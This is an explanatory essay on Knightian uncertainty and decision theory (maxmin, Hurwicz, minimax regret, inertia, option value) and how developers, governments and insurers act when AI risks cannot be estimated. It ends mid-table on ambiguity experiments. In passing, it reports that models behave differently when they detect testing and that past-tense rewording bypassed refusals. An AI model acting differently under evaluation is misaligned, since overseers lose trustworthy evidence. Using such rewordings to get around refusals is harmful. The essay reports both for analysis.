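# How states and firms behave when they cannot estimate the risks of AI

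## What does it mean to say that an AI risk cannot be estimated?

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many different jobs, from writing software to answering questions about virology. They bring large benefits but also dangers, and nobody knows how to estimate the probability of some of those dangers. For example, a model might help an amateur build a biological weapon, or a system acting on its own might escape its operators' control. Governments, insurers and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable systems) still have to decide whether to carry on as before, take some precautions, or press ahead harder. The phrase "cannot be estimated" covers several kinds of ignorance, and which option they tend to choose depends partly on which kind they face.

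### Risk, uncertainty and radical uncertainty

The usual starting point is a distinction that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for dangers that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. Anyone can work out the chance of rolling a six with a fair die without throwing it. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting how many houses of a given type burned last year. Knight explained that counting works because the insurer has a group of similar cases. One householder cannot know whether his house will burn, but a company that insures ten thousand houses can treats its losses as a fixed yearly cost. The method fails without such a group, as in Knight's example of a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer can do the sums and form an opinion, but his situation has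 too few parallels for anyone to tabulate how often such opinions turn out wrong.

John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921, now part of *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*) that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds to the "weight" of the argument, meaning the amount of evidence behind it. Two officials may both put the chance of an accident at 5%, one after reading thirty years of records and the other after reading a memo. Most people would treat the two estimates differently, even though the numbers match. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), Keynes wrote that "we simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. He called these matters uncertain, but did not apply the word to roulette.

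Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, when someone can list the possible outcomes but cannot put reliable probabilities on them. It is worse when the list itself is incomplete, which the economists John Kay and Mervyn King (2020) call radical uncertainty. Knight put events so "revolutionary and unexpected" that missing them hardly counts as a mistake in a separate category. The English economist G. L. S. Shackle explained why an incomplete list makes the probabilities wrong, as Svetlova and van Elst (2012) recount in *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?* Suppose an analyst lists five possible outcomes, with probabilities that add up to one, and someone then thinks of a sixth. Its probability has to come out of the other five, so all the earlier figures were too high, however carefully the analyst arrived at them.

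All three conditions occur in AI. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is a risk in the narrow sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a study of over 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). With that many cases, a hospital can calculate the rate of such answers, which will be useful as long as the model and the patients stay roughly the same.

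The risk that AI will help someone make a biological weapon is a case of Knightian uncertainty, because the outcome is easy to name but nobody can estimate its probability. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such a weapon. Those results don't give a probability, and even a reassuring result wouldn't. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, teams playing hostile groups planned a biological attack, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the same teams would have done better later on, or found some other way to do enormous harm with the model.

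Radical uncertainty is hard to illustrate, because any danger one can describe has already been thought of, but a small past case gives some idea of it. Developers had trained models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers then showed that putting a request into the past tense could get around the refusal. A tester working through a list of possible attacks would have found this one only by thinking to change the tense. Carpenter and colleagues believe that gaps of this kind, on a much larger scale, are the central difficulty with frontier AI, because many of its possible harms have not happened and nobody has thought of them. This is not true of all AI risks, since biological weapons have long been a recognized danger. A typical developer faces all three conditions at once, about different dangers.

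### The Bayesian objection

Many economists deny that Knight's distinction marks anything real. Frank Ramsey began the attack in *Truth and Probability* (1926) by criticizing Keynes's view that probability is a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, which sometimes has no numerical value. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive these relations, and he suspected that other people could not either, since they agreed so little about them. He proposed studying degrees of belief instead and finding a way to measure them.

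He and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to measure degrees of belief. Suppose a minister can buy a ticket that pays $100 if an AI-assisted attack kills more than a thousand people before 2030. If she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at $4, her degree of belief in the attack is 4%, even if she says she doesn't know how likely it is. If she also pays $99 for a ticket that pays $100 when no such attack occurs, she has spent $103 to collect $100, and loses $3 whatever happens. To avoid sure losses, her prices have to obey the laws of probability. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the idea from bets to choices in general. He showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if she had a probability p(s) for every state of the world s, and chose the act with the highest sum of p(s) × u(s), where u(s) is how much she values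 what the act brings her in that state. On this view there is no separate category of unmeasurable danger, and a regulator who approves a technology reveals a probability by approving it.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) argues that people can face uncertainty even if an observer can infer subjective probabilities from their choices. An observer could do the same with his two Labradors, based on how they respond to cars and strangers, and nobody would conclude that the dogs never face uncertainty. In another example, which Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist who is pressed for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000 will give one, but it is hard to see who would act on it. Sunstein then asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%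 or 60%, and sees no basis on which anyone could choose.

A Bayesian can reasonably reply that Ramsey never promised such a basis. The theory requires only that a person's beliefs be coherent, and 10% and 60% can each belong to a coherent set. That makes the theory unhelpful to a regulator, who has to justify the figure to people with other coherent sets of beliefs. Svetlova and van Elst observe that Savage's model does not cover where the probabilities come from. The betting argument also assumes that the minister would buy or sell the ticket at the same price. If she would pay no more than $1 for it and sell it for no less than $15, her behaviour reveals a range of probabilities, and theorists have developed formal decision rules for people whose beliefs take this form.

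Sunstein concedes that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation. Regulators of food safety and air pollution have many repeated cases to draw on. In other areas, an agency can often put a probability between, say, 1% and 5%, and such "bounded" uncertainty may be enough to act on. Sometimes an agency can act without any probabilities. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the agency should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. But this method fails when a technology's costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to enormous, which is how many people see advanced AI.

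### Holding a number without trusting it

For predicting how people will act, whether a probability is warranted matters less than whether the person who holds it treats it as warranted. Knight thought that business people form an estimate and also judge how good it is. He wrote that their actions depend "as much upon the amount of confidence in that opinion" as on the opinion itself.

A hypothetical company could spend $10 million on a safeguard that would eliminate the risk of a $1 billion loss. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1%. The company's own analysts estimate 3%, but the managers don't buy it. A strict Bayesian will infer that the managers believe the chance is below 1%, or that they expect other people to bear most of the loss. Knight's account allows another explanation, that they accept 3% as the best available guess but don't think it is reliable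 enough to justify the spending. A single refusal can't show which explanation is right, but a series of decisions might. Managers who believe the chance is lower will change their decision only if new evidence raises their estimate, whereas managers who distrust the 3% might change theirs when a second, independent team also arrives at 3%.

Knight admitted an exception. He thought that someone facing a single isolated case will turn a hunch into odds and regard them like any other odds, so whether the uncertainty is measurable does not affect how that person acts. He thought that few decisions are isolated in this way, apart from those that stake a person's whole fortune or life. Taken literally, this exception favours the Bayesians just where worries about AI are greatest, because a catastrophe that ended civilisation would not be one of a series. It does not support their view when applied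 to an insurer, which needs a pool of similar cases to stay in business.

Keynes was more interested in what people do once they notice that they do not know. They still have to act, so they fall back on habits, which Sunstein quotes. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than experience has shown it to be. Sunstein's AI example is the thought that new technologies have not brought horrific harm before, so AI will not either. People also treat existing prices and opinion as correctly summing up the future, and they copy the majority in the hope that it is better informed. Keynes thought these habits were flimsy and could collapse suddenly. While they last, they should lead a state or firm to stay close to what it did before or to what its competitors are doing.

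### Why AI dangers resist estimation

The most obvious obstacle is the lack of past cases. Carpenter and colleagues point out that when a new drug might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like, how to detect it and what it does to a patient. The only unknown is how often this drug causes it, which trials can measure. Even so, medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such cases. Analysts of AI catastrophe have no comparable record of past cases, and they are prone to what Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem, inferring future dangers only from past ones.

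A longer record would be of limited help because AI systems change so quickly. Fire statistics remain useful to insurers from year to year because houses change slowly. The best AI models improve markedly from month to month, and it is unclear how well one model's accident record predicts its successor's. Rules become outdated for the same reason. Some identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers have since made large gains by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which a training threshold misses.

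Tests are less useful for estimating the risks of AI than crash tests are for cars, because AI test results are a poor guide to behaviour in real use. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. Some tests use multiple-choice questions that a model can get right by shortcuts. In one study, tuning models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks barely reflected this. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and some behave differently when they can. Testing can therefore change the behaviour it is meant to sample, so the results may not represent how a model behaves in use.

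Whether an AI risk can be estimated depends partly on who is estimating it. Developers know what went into the training data, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for legitimate commercial or security reasons. They also use internal systems more capable than any available to the public. Outsiders cannot check by building their own, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A government ministry may therefore have no basis for estimating a risk that the developer understands somewhat better. But even developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge from training, and they often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer.

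More disclosure and better tests would remove some of this ignorance, but Shackle's work suggests that some would remain. He called important economic decisions "crucial experiments" because making them changes the conditions in which they were made, so nobody can repeat them. The release of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, is an example, since the developer cannot take it back.

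### The evidence dilemma

Sunstein accepts that waiting is sometimes sensible when ignorance shrinks with time. Until 2023, guidance for US federal agencies advised them to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but it also warned that delay has costs. An agency needs the missing information to weigh those costs against the value of what it might learn by waiting.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face because AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects comes in slowly. A government that acts early must rely on weak evidence and may entrench a rule that does nothing or does harm, but waiting for strong evidence may leave the public exposed.

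An earlier version of this idea appears in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which argued that society can easily change a young technology but cannot foresee which changes it will need. By the time the harm is plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge emphasized this loss of control, while Bengio and colleagues stress the harm that may happen during the wait. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. He did not dwell on a complication that AI adds, which is that the systems being studied may have changed by the time the evidence is in, so waiting may yield little knowledge despite its drawbacks.

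### Three responses, and what counts as doing nothing

An actor that cannot judge a danger may respond with inaction, which means keeping to its status quo, the course it will follow unless it decides otherwise. It may hedge, which means accepting a loss now to limit the worst outcome or keep options open, without giving up the activity. Or it may make an aggressive move, which means speeding up, committing more resources or striking first because it cannot judge the danger or a rival's position. A temporary pause is a hedge because it keeps open the option of continuing. A permanent ban gives up the activity, so it fits none of these three responses.

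These definitions depend on why an actor did something as well as what it did, so classifying cases is harder than it sounds. A company that builds a huge data centre is making an aggressive move in this sense if it fears what an unseen competitor may have, but not if it is building because it expects large profits. Outsiders can see the data centre, but they have to infer the reason from timing, internal documents and what the company did when it felt more certain.

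The same word can also describe opposite conduct, depending on where the actor started.

| Actor | Inaction | Hedging | Aggressive move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Keeps training larger models on schedule | Releases a model with extra safeguards, or to a few users first | Cuts testing short because a rival may be ahead |
| Government without AI rules | Leaves the technology unregulated | Requires companies to report incidents, or hires its own testers | Pours money into a national programme in case another state has a lead |
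| Insurer | Renews old policies that never mention AI | Caps what it will pay for losses involving AI | Sells large AI policies early to capture the market |

A developer that cannot judge the danger and so sticks to its plan will train a bigger model next year. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that at this rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Slowing down would change the plan, so someone has to argue for it. In a legislature, someone has to argue for new rules. Most AI risk management is still voluntary, so a parliament that cannot make up its mind leaves the decision with the developers. If both sides keep to their status quo, capabilities grow quickly and the rules stay the same, although neither side has chosen that combination.

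A large organisation may have more than one status quo. Governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, so a state's industry ministry may already be funding data centres while its safety regulator has yet to write a rule. If neither changes course, the ministry will keep funding data centres and the state will still have no rule from its regulator.

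## What do theories of choice without probabilities predict?

The minister whose ticket prices implied a range of probabilities, from 1% to 15%, cannot just pick the act with the highest expected value, because that may be one act at 1% and another at 15%. Since about 1950, economists and statisticians have developed several rules for such cases. They mostly meant these rules as advice, or as an account of what a consistent person would do, but we can derive a prediction from each rule by assuming that a state or firm follows it. The predictions differ a great deal, even when the payoffs and beliefs are the same.

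### Three acts and a range of probabilities

Suppose a developer has a new kind of AI system that is either safe or dangerous. Going ahead at full speed is worth 100 to the developer if the system is safs, but causes a catastrophe worth −1,000 if it is dangerous. Proceeding in stages, with a few users at first, is worth 60 if the system is safe and −200 if it is dangerous. Halting is worth 0 either way. These numbers measure how much the developer cares about each result, not necessarily in money. The developer's experts agree only that the probability of danger, p, lies between 1% and 30%.

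The expected value of going ahead is 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 100 − 1,100p. The expected value of going ahead in stages is 60 − 260p.

| Act | Expected value if p = 1% | Expected value if p = 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 89 | −230 | 230 |
| Proceed in stages | 57.4 | −18 | 31.6 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 89 |

A Bayesian with a single probability p would go ahead if p is below about 4.8%, proceed in stages if it is between 4.8% and about 23%, and halt if it is higher. The experts' range overlaps all three zones, so the developer needs a further rule.

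### Judging each act by its worst case

The maxmin rule is the most cautious. The developer works out each act's expected value under the least favourable probability in the range, and chooses the act for which this figure is highest. If E(a, p) is the expected value of act a when the probability of danger is p, the developer picks the act that maximises

min over p of E(a, p).

The three figures are −230, −18 and 0, so the developer halts. Strict versions of the precautionary principle give similar advice.

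The statistician Abraham Wald proposed an early form of the rule for people with no probabilities at all. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) introduced the version with a range in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, published in a journal in 1989. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she had a set of probabilities and applied the maxmin rule to it. One axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that if she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives a simple example in which one bet pays 1 in the first of two possible states of the world and nothing in the second, and another bet does the reverse. Someone who knows nothing about the states may not care which bet she gets, but she may well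 prefer half of each, which pays ½ for certain. The rule also accounts for the preference for known odds that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961.

A maxmin actor doesn't always halt, because mixing options can remove uncertainty. Suppose other companies are building similar systems, and the developer could start a programme of defences against them. The programme is worth −40 if such systems are safe and 360 if they are dangerous. Its expected value could be as low as −36, so a maxmin developer would reject it on its own, just as it rejects proceeding in stages. But if the payoffs add up, running the programme while proceeding in stages is worth 20 if the systems are safe and 160 if they are dangerous. The expected value is then at least 21.4, so the developer does both. On this theory, a cautious firm's decision to stop may depend on whether it can find something that pays off when its main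 project goes wrong.

The prediction also depends on halting being worth 0. If halting were worth less than −18 to the developer, perhaps because its best engineers would leave, it would proceed in stages instead.

Leonard Savage objected to Wald's form of the rule because evidence has too little effect on the choice. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) gives the example of a man who wonders whether the ladder he is about to climb is defective. A new ladder costs 1. The old one is worth 1 to him if it is sound and −10 if it breaks. If he looks only at the worst result, he will throw the old ladder away even if tests show that it is probably sound. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's version, evidence can change the choice if it narrows the range of probabilities. The developer would switch from halting to stages if tests brought the top of its range below 23%,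 and would go ahead if they brought it below 4.8%. Tests that made the low probabilities more believable but left 30% possible would not change its choice.

### Giving the best case some weight

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that looks at the best case as well. The actor puts a weight α, between 0 and 1, on the worst case and the rest on the best case. For a range of probabilities, this means choosing the act that maximises

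α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value).

Going ahead scores 89 − 319α, proceeding in stages scores 57.4 − 75.4α, and halting scores 0. The developer goes ahead if α is below about 0.13, proceeds in stages if it is between about 0.13 and about 0.76, and halts if it is higher. When α = 1, this rule is the same as the maxmin rule.

Under Hurwicz's rule, a developer can act more boldly because it doesn't know p. A Bayesian certain that p is 15.5%, the middle of the range, would choose stages. A developer that knows only the range, and has α = 0.1, scores going ahead at 57.1 and stages at 49.9, so it goes ahead. If it had been planning to proceed in stages, this would be an aggressive move. None of the other rules in this section would make it switch from stages to going ahead on these numbers.

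Hurwicz had in mind people who know even less than this developer. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) describe complete ignorance, in which a person knows nothing that distinguishes one possible state of the world from another. Their framework does not assume a fixed list of states, and they place it closer to Shackle than to Ramsey or Savage. A Bayesian can express complete ignorance only by giving every state the same probability. In the developer's case that would make p 50%, and the developer would halt.

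*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), an essay on the rule's history, shows why complete ignorance leads to rules that use only the best and worst cases. An ignorant person should not care which state brings which payoff, or how finely the states are divided. If one act pays 0, 0 and 100 in three states and another pays 100, 100 and 0, she can merge the first two states, because each act pays the same in both. The acts then pay 0 and 100, and 100 and 0, so she has no reason to prefer either. But the second act's original payoffs are 0, 100 and 100 in a different order, so she must be indifferent between succeeding in one state out of three and succeeding in two. An act that pays 0, 50 and 100 is at least as good as one that pays 0, 0 and 100, and no better than one that pays 0, 100 and 100. She must therefore rate all three the same, whatever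 the middle payoff is.

This is hard to accept, because an option that yields 0, 100 and 100 is never worse than one that yields 0, 0 and 100, and is better in one state. If we also require the decision maker to prefer the first option, the axioms contradict each other. The essay concludes that looking only at the extremes is too restrictive. That seems right for AI, where many possible harms, such as a wave of fraud or an accident that kills dozens of people, fall between perfect safety and catastrophe. A government that followed Hurwicz's rule literally would be indifferent between two policies that differed only in how well they dealt with such harms.

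### Avoiding the largest regret

Savage measured how far an act falls short of the best act available in the same circumstances. He called this the "loss" and disliked the word "regret" as too emotional, but "regret" has stuck. The minimax regret rule tells the actor to choose the act a that minimises

max over p of [best available expected value at p − E(a, p)].

If p is 1%, going ahead is best, with a value of 89. Proceeding in stages falls short of that by 31.6 and halting by 89. If p is 30%, halting is best, and going ahead falls short by 230 and proceeding in stages by 18. The largest shortfall, or regret, is therefore 230 for going ahead, 31.6 for proceeding in stages and 89 for halting. The developer proceeds in stages because that keeps the largest possible regret smallest.

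The answer depends on using the range. Savage applied the rule to states of the world without probabilities. On the raw payoffs, the regrets are 1,000, 200 and 100, so the same developer halts. Savage also allowed an actor to choose by lottery. With the range, a lottery that gives stages about a 94% chance and full speed about 6% would cut the largest regret slightly, to 29.8, but a company would probably find this hard to explain to its shareholders.

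Savage defended the rule as a rule of thumb for cases where the largest possible loss is small, not as a way to identify the best act. Someone who follows it can tell a critic exactly how large that loss is, and the critic usually cannot give the same assurance about another act. This suggests that the rule may appeal most to officials who expect criticism whatever happens.

He also adapted the rule to groups whose members share the same aims but disagree about probabilities. Each member estimates the loss from each act, and the group picks the act whose largest estimated loss is smallest. If one adviser to a government is sure that p is 1% and another is sure that it is 30%, they can settle on stages. The optimist thinks this gives up 31.6, and the pessimist thinks it gives up 18. Savage called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because it ignores how many people hold each opinion. One adviser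 at 30% has as much influence as ninety-nine at 1%. Members also have a reason to exaggerate their views.

The statistician Herman Chernoff found another problem: adding an option can change the choice among the old ones. Suppose the developer could also choose the defence programme described above, but could not combine it with another act. The programme's expected value is −36 at 1% and 80 at 30%. Adding it raises the largest regret for proceeding in stages to 98 and leaves that for halting at 89, while the programme's own largest regret is 125. The developer now halts, because halting has the smallest of the three, even though it could still proceed in stages and has rejected the programme. Savage compared this to a customer who is about to buy chicken, learns that the butcher also has geese, and takes duck instead. He added that a banquet committee might do this quite naturally, because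 a new option changes what each member feels he is giving up. If governments decide like committees, a proposal that nobody adopts may still affect what they do.

### Keeping to the status quo

In Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, the actor compares every alternative with what it is already doing. The economist Truman Bewley's inertia rule allows a move from the status quo s to another act a only if

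E(a, p) > E(s, p) for every p in the range.

No act in the example passes this test against any other. Going ahead beats proceeding in stages by 31.6 if p is 1% but loses by 212 if p is 30%. Halting is worse than both at 1% and better than both at 30%. So a developer keeps doing what it was already doing, whether that was going ahead, proceeding in stages or halting. Developers with identical beliefs and payoffs could therefore continue to act differently.

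According to *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 2000), the wider the range, the fewer alternatives beat the status quo and the less likely the actor is to move. Research that narrows the range may still not change what an actor does. A developer at full speed will switch to stages once it accepts that p is at least 4.8%. A government that has banned the system will allow stages once it accepts that p is no more than 23%. If years of study narrow the range from 1–30% to 4–25%, both will still be following the rule correctly by not moving.

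Bewley's rule can also give an actor reason to abandon its current plan without determining which alternative it should choose. If new evidence raises the bottom of the range to 10% and leaves the top at 30%, proceeding in stages and halting are both better than going ahead at every probability in the range. But stages are better than halting at 10% and worse at 30%, so the rule does not rank the two. The Reserve Bank paper mentions possible fixes, including the crude one of picking a midpoint.

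Gilboa and colleagues connect Bewley's rule with maxmin. They use Bewley's rule for objectively rational preferences, which a person can convince others are right, and maxmin for subjectively rational ones, which others cannot convince her are wrong. Under Bewley's rule, she prefers one act to another only when every probability in the range supports that preference. When the probabilities conflict, she still has to choose, and if she then defaults to an act with a certain result, her choices follow maxmin. The two rules agree whenever the status quo is the certain act, as it is for a government that has not yet allowed a technology. For a developer that is already scaling up, Bewley's rule predicts that it will continue, because that is the status quo, while maxmin predicts that it will stop, because stopping is the certain act.

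### The value of waiting

An actor may also hold back because it expects to know more later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory loses the option of waiting for news about whether the factory will be profitable, and Pindyck counts this loss as a cost of investing, just like the price of the machines. Bernanke, in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), states the rule that a firm should commit only when the cost of delaying the project exceeds the expected value of what it would learn by waiting. In simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), it could be best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost.

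*Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski 2024) explains the calculation with an unemployed worker who has two periods left to work. She can accept today's wage offer for both periods, or live on benefits now and see another offer next period. The chance to see a second offer is worth more than the average offer, because she can turn down a bad one.

A developer deciding whether to publish the weights of its system is in a similar position, since it can never take them back. Publishing today has the same payoffs as going ahead, 100 or −1,000. Suppose a test that takes a year will show for certain whether the system is safe, and the delay cuts the gain from 100 to 80. The developer will publish next year only if the system passes, so waiting is worth

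(1 − p) × 80 + p × 0 = 80 − 80p.

Waiting is better than publishing today whenever p is above about 2%. Simply comparing expected gains and losses would have favoured publishing today for any p up to about 9%. Waiting is worth between 56 and 79.2 over the experts' range, so it is better than halting or proceeding in stages at every probability in that range. Maxmin and minimax regret both favour waiting. A developer that follows the inertia rule and had already planned to publish would still do so, because publishing today is worth 9.8 more than waiting if p is 1%.

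The result depends on a good test. If the test passes all safe systems and one in four dangerous ones, a developer that initially put the probability of danger at 30% would still put it at about 9.7% after a pass. Publishing next year would then have an expected value of about −24.5, so the developer would not publish and would gain nothing from the year of testing. A developer that started at 1% would publish after a pass. Waiting is therefore worth less to the more worried developer, at least with a test of this quality. This is a problem for AI, where systems can behave differently under test.

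Delaying a decision doesn't always keep options open, because waiting can itself be the irreversible step. If a minister waits for more evidence before making a rule, the developer is free to publish the model's weights today, and neither of them can recall the weights afterwards. If the minister shares the developer's payoffs, doing nothing gives her the 89 to −230 of immediate publication, while a one-year ban keeps her options open and gives her the 79.2 to 56 of waiting. A ban can also close off an option. If a year's pause would scatter the developer's staff and it could never restart, the pause would be worth 0, the same as halting.

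### What the theories leave out

All of these rules were designed for a single person with one set of payoffs, and even Savage's group has to share its aims. States and firms are often more divided than that, and their internal procedures can make them look to outsiders as if they cannot estimate a danger, even when everyone inside has an estimate they trust. Suppose a board has two directors who each maximise expected value, one sure that p is 1% and the other sure that it is 30%. If the board can change its plans only by unanimous vote, it will behave exactly as Bewley's rule predicts, because one director will object to any move.

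A company's payoffs may also differ from the public's. Because it can go bankrupt, a company might lose only 150 in a catastrophe even if the public loses 1,000. Going ahead at full speed is then worth at least 25 to the company at every probability in the range, and always beats both proceeding in stages and halting. All four rules therefore predict full speed from any starting point. The company would be acting in its own interest, though an observer who used the public's payoffs would attribute its choice to optimism or inertia.

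The theories do not explain where the range comes from either. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set of probabilities is inferred from a person's choices, so it may reflect her attitude to uncertainty as well as her evidence. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that many people find maxmin unreasonable when the set contains everything the evidence allows, and discuss using a smaller one. A smaller set can change the decision. If the experts' range is 1% to 30% but the managers take seriously only 1% to 4%, a maxmin developer will go ahead at full speed. *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (Bewley, 2011) offers a partial remedy. It defines a standard measure of uncertainty aversion, and each level of that measure fixes a set of probabilities for a common kind of statistical model. But the method is designed for estimating relationships in data, and there is little relevant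 data on a catastrophe that has never happened.

An analyst who can choose the rule, the range and the status quo after the decision can explain almost anything. Hurwicz's rule alone allows all three acts in the example, depending on α. Maxmin does too if the analyst can adjust the top of the range. To make a prediction, the analyst has to fix the rule, range and status quo beforehand from evidence other than the decision itself, such as board papers that record the estimates or a published schedule that shows what the developer already planned to do.

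### How to tell the rules apart

A developer that halts may be following maxmin, or it may be a Bayesian that believes p is 30%. The two would choose differently about the defence programme. The Bayesian values it at 80 and would fund it. The maxmin developer judges each option at the probability where that option does worst, which for the programme is 1%, so it values the programme at −36 and would reject it. If an actor stops because of a danger but will not pay for something that is useful only if the danger is real, even though it has the money, that is evidence against the pessimistic Bayesian explanation.

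Testing for inertia requires a change in the default that brings no news about the danger. For example, a court might strike down a ban on a technicality and so make going ahead the new default. An actor that follows Bewley's rule may then accept the activity it would have kept banned the day before, whereas maxmin, Hurwicz and minimax regret predict no change as long as the payoffs stay the same. Some defaults carry information, however. *On Deciding When to Decide* (Gilboa and Wang, 2017) gives the example of an employee choosing a pension contribution. If the form's designers made the most common choice the default, an employee who knows little may be wise to copy it, so keeping to a default is not necessarily inertia in Bewley's sense. A default set by a technicality is a better test because it carries much less information.

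Someone who is waiting for information will pay for tests that could change the decision, and will decide at once on learning that no more evidence is coming. Someone who simply cannot decide may keep delaying even then. A ministry that keeps postponing a rule "until the science is clearer" is therefore more likely to be waiting for information if it has commissioned some of the science and can say what result would make it act.

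## Do people and firms avoid bets with unknown odds?

Maxmin, inertia and the other rules describe what someone might do when they have only a range of probabilities. To find out what people do, experimenters usually offer them a choice between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds. In the classic version most people avoid the unknown odds, but this preference can weaken or reverse when winning is unlikely, when people stand to lose money, or when they know the subject of the bet well. Almost none of these experiments involve firms. The best evidence on firms comes from insurers, which have to decide what to do about dangers they cannot price.

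### Two urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns that each hold 100 balls. One has 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other can have any mix of red and black, and the player doesn't know the mix. The player bets on a colour and wins $100 if it comes up. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but most would rather draw from the 50–50 urn whether they are betting on red or black.

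Economists call these answers the Ellsberg paradox because no single set of probabilities fits them. Someone who prefers the 50–50 urn when betting on red seems to think that the unknown urn has less than a 50% chance of producing red. If she also prefers it when betting on black, she seems to think the same about black. But her two probabilities should add up to 100%, because every ball is either red or black. Most of the people who answered Ellsberg's questions did not bet as if the unknown urn's chances were equal. Knight had imagined almost the same comparison and thought that the ignorant player would have to bet that way.

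A version with a single urn conflicts more directly with Savage's axioms. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People often choose A over B, and D over C. Let r, b and y be a player's probabilities for the three colours. Choosing A over B means that r > b, but choosing D over C means that b + y > r + y, and therefore that b > r. The two bets in each pair pay the same amount if the ball is yellow, so on Savage's reasoning the yellow balls should not affect the choice. They do affect it, because a player who wins on either black or yellow knows that exactly 60 of the 90 balls will pay.

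The maxmin rule accounts for this if the player considers every possible mix of black and yellow. The lowest chance of winning is then 1/3 for A, 0 for B, 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D. Ellsberg pointed out that rules based only on the best and worst payoffs don't account for it, because every bet pays $100 at best and nothing at worst.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He collected answers to hypothetical questions "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", although the economist John Chipman had found much the same in a proper experiment. Ellsberg was impressed that thoughtful people often kept to their choices after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms. Savage was one of them, and Ellsberg wrote that he had been reluctant to test Savage again. Others, including Paul Samuelson, obeyed the axioms. A little evidence about the unknown urn did not change the pattern much. A player who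 had drawn one red and one black ball from it would pay somewhat more to bet on it, but still much less than she would pay to bet on the 50–50 urn.

Ellsberg called what these people disliked "ambiguity". Ambiguity depends on how much information someone has, how reliable it is and how far the sources agree, so it can be high even when there is plenty of information. He expected to find it in the results of research and development and in the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, both of which the head of an AI company has to deal with.

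### Unlikely gains and losses

In Ellsberg's examples, the player has a fair chance of winning money and can't lose any. Later experimenters also tested unlikely gains and losses, and Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) review much of this work in *Ambiguity attitudes*. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, used it to predict that people would avoid unknown odds when a gain is fairly likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek them when a gain is unlikely or a loss is fairly likely.

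The older studies differed in their methods, so Kocher and colleagues tested all of these cases in the same way. Their 501 subjects, aged about 24 on average, each started with €20 and saw only one kind of bet. They chose between two bags of 100 coloured chips, one with a known mix and one with an unknown mix. Each subject had picked a personal colour before hearing the rules, so they had no reason to suspect that the experimenters had filled the unknown bag against them. In some treatments the unknown bag had up to two colours, so the natural guess for the chance of drawing any one colour was 50%. In others it had up to ten colours, so the natural guess was 10%.

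| Bet | Chose the unknown bag (all subjects) | Chose the unknown bag (subjects not close to neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 38.9% | 15.4% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% | 64.7% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 57.7% | 71.4% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% | 28.0% |

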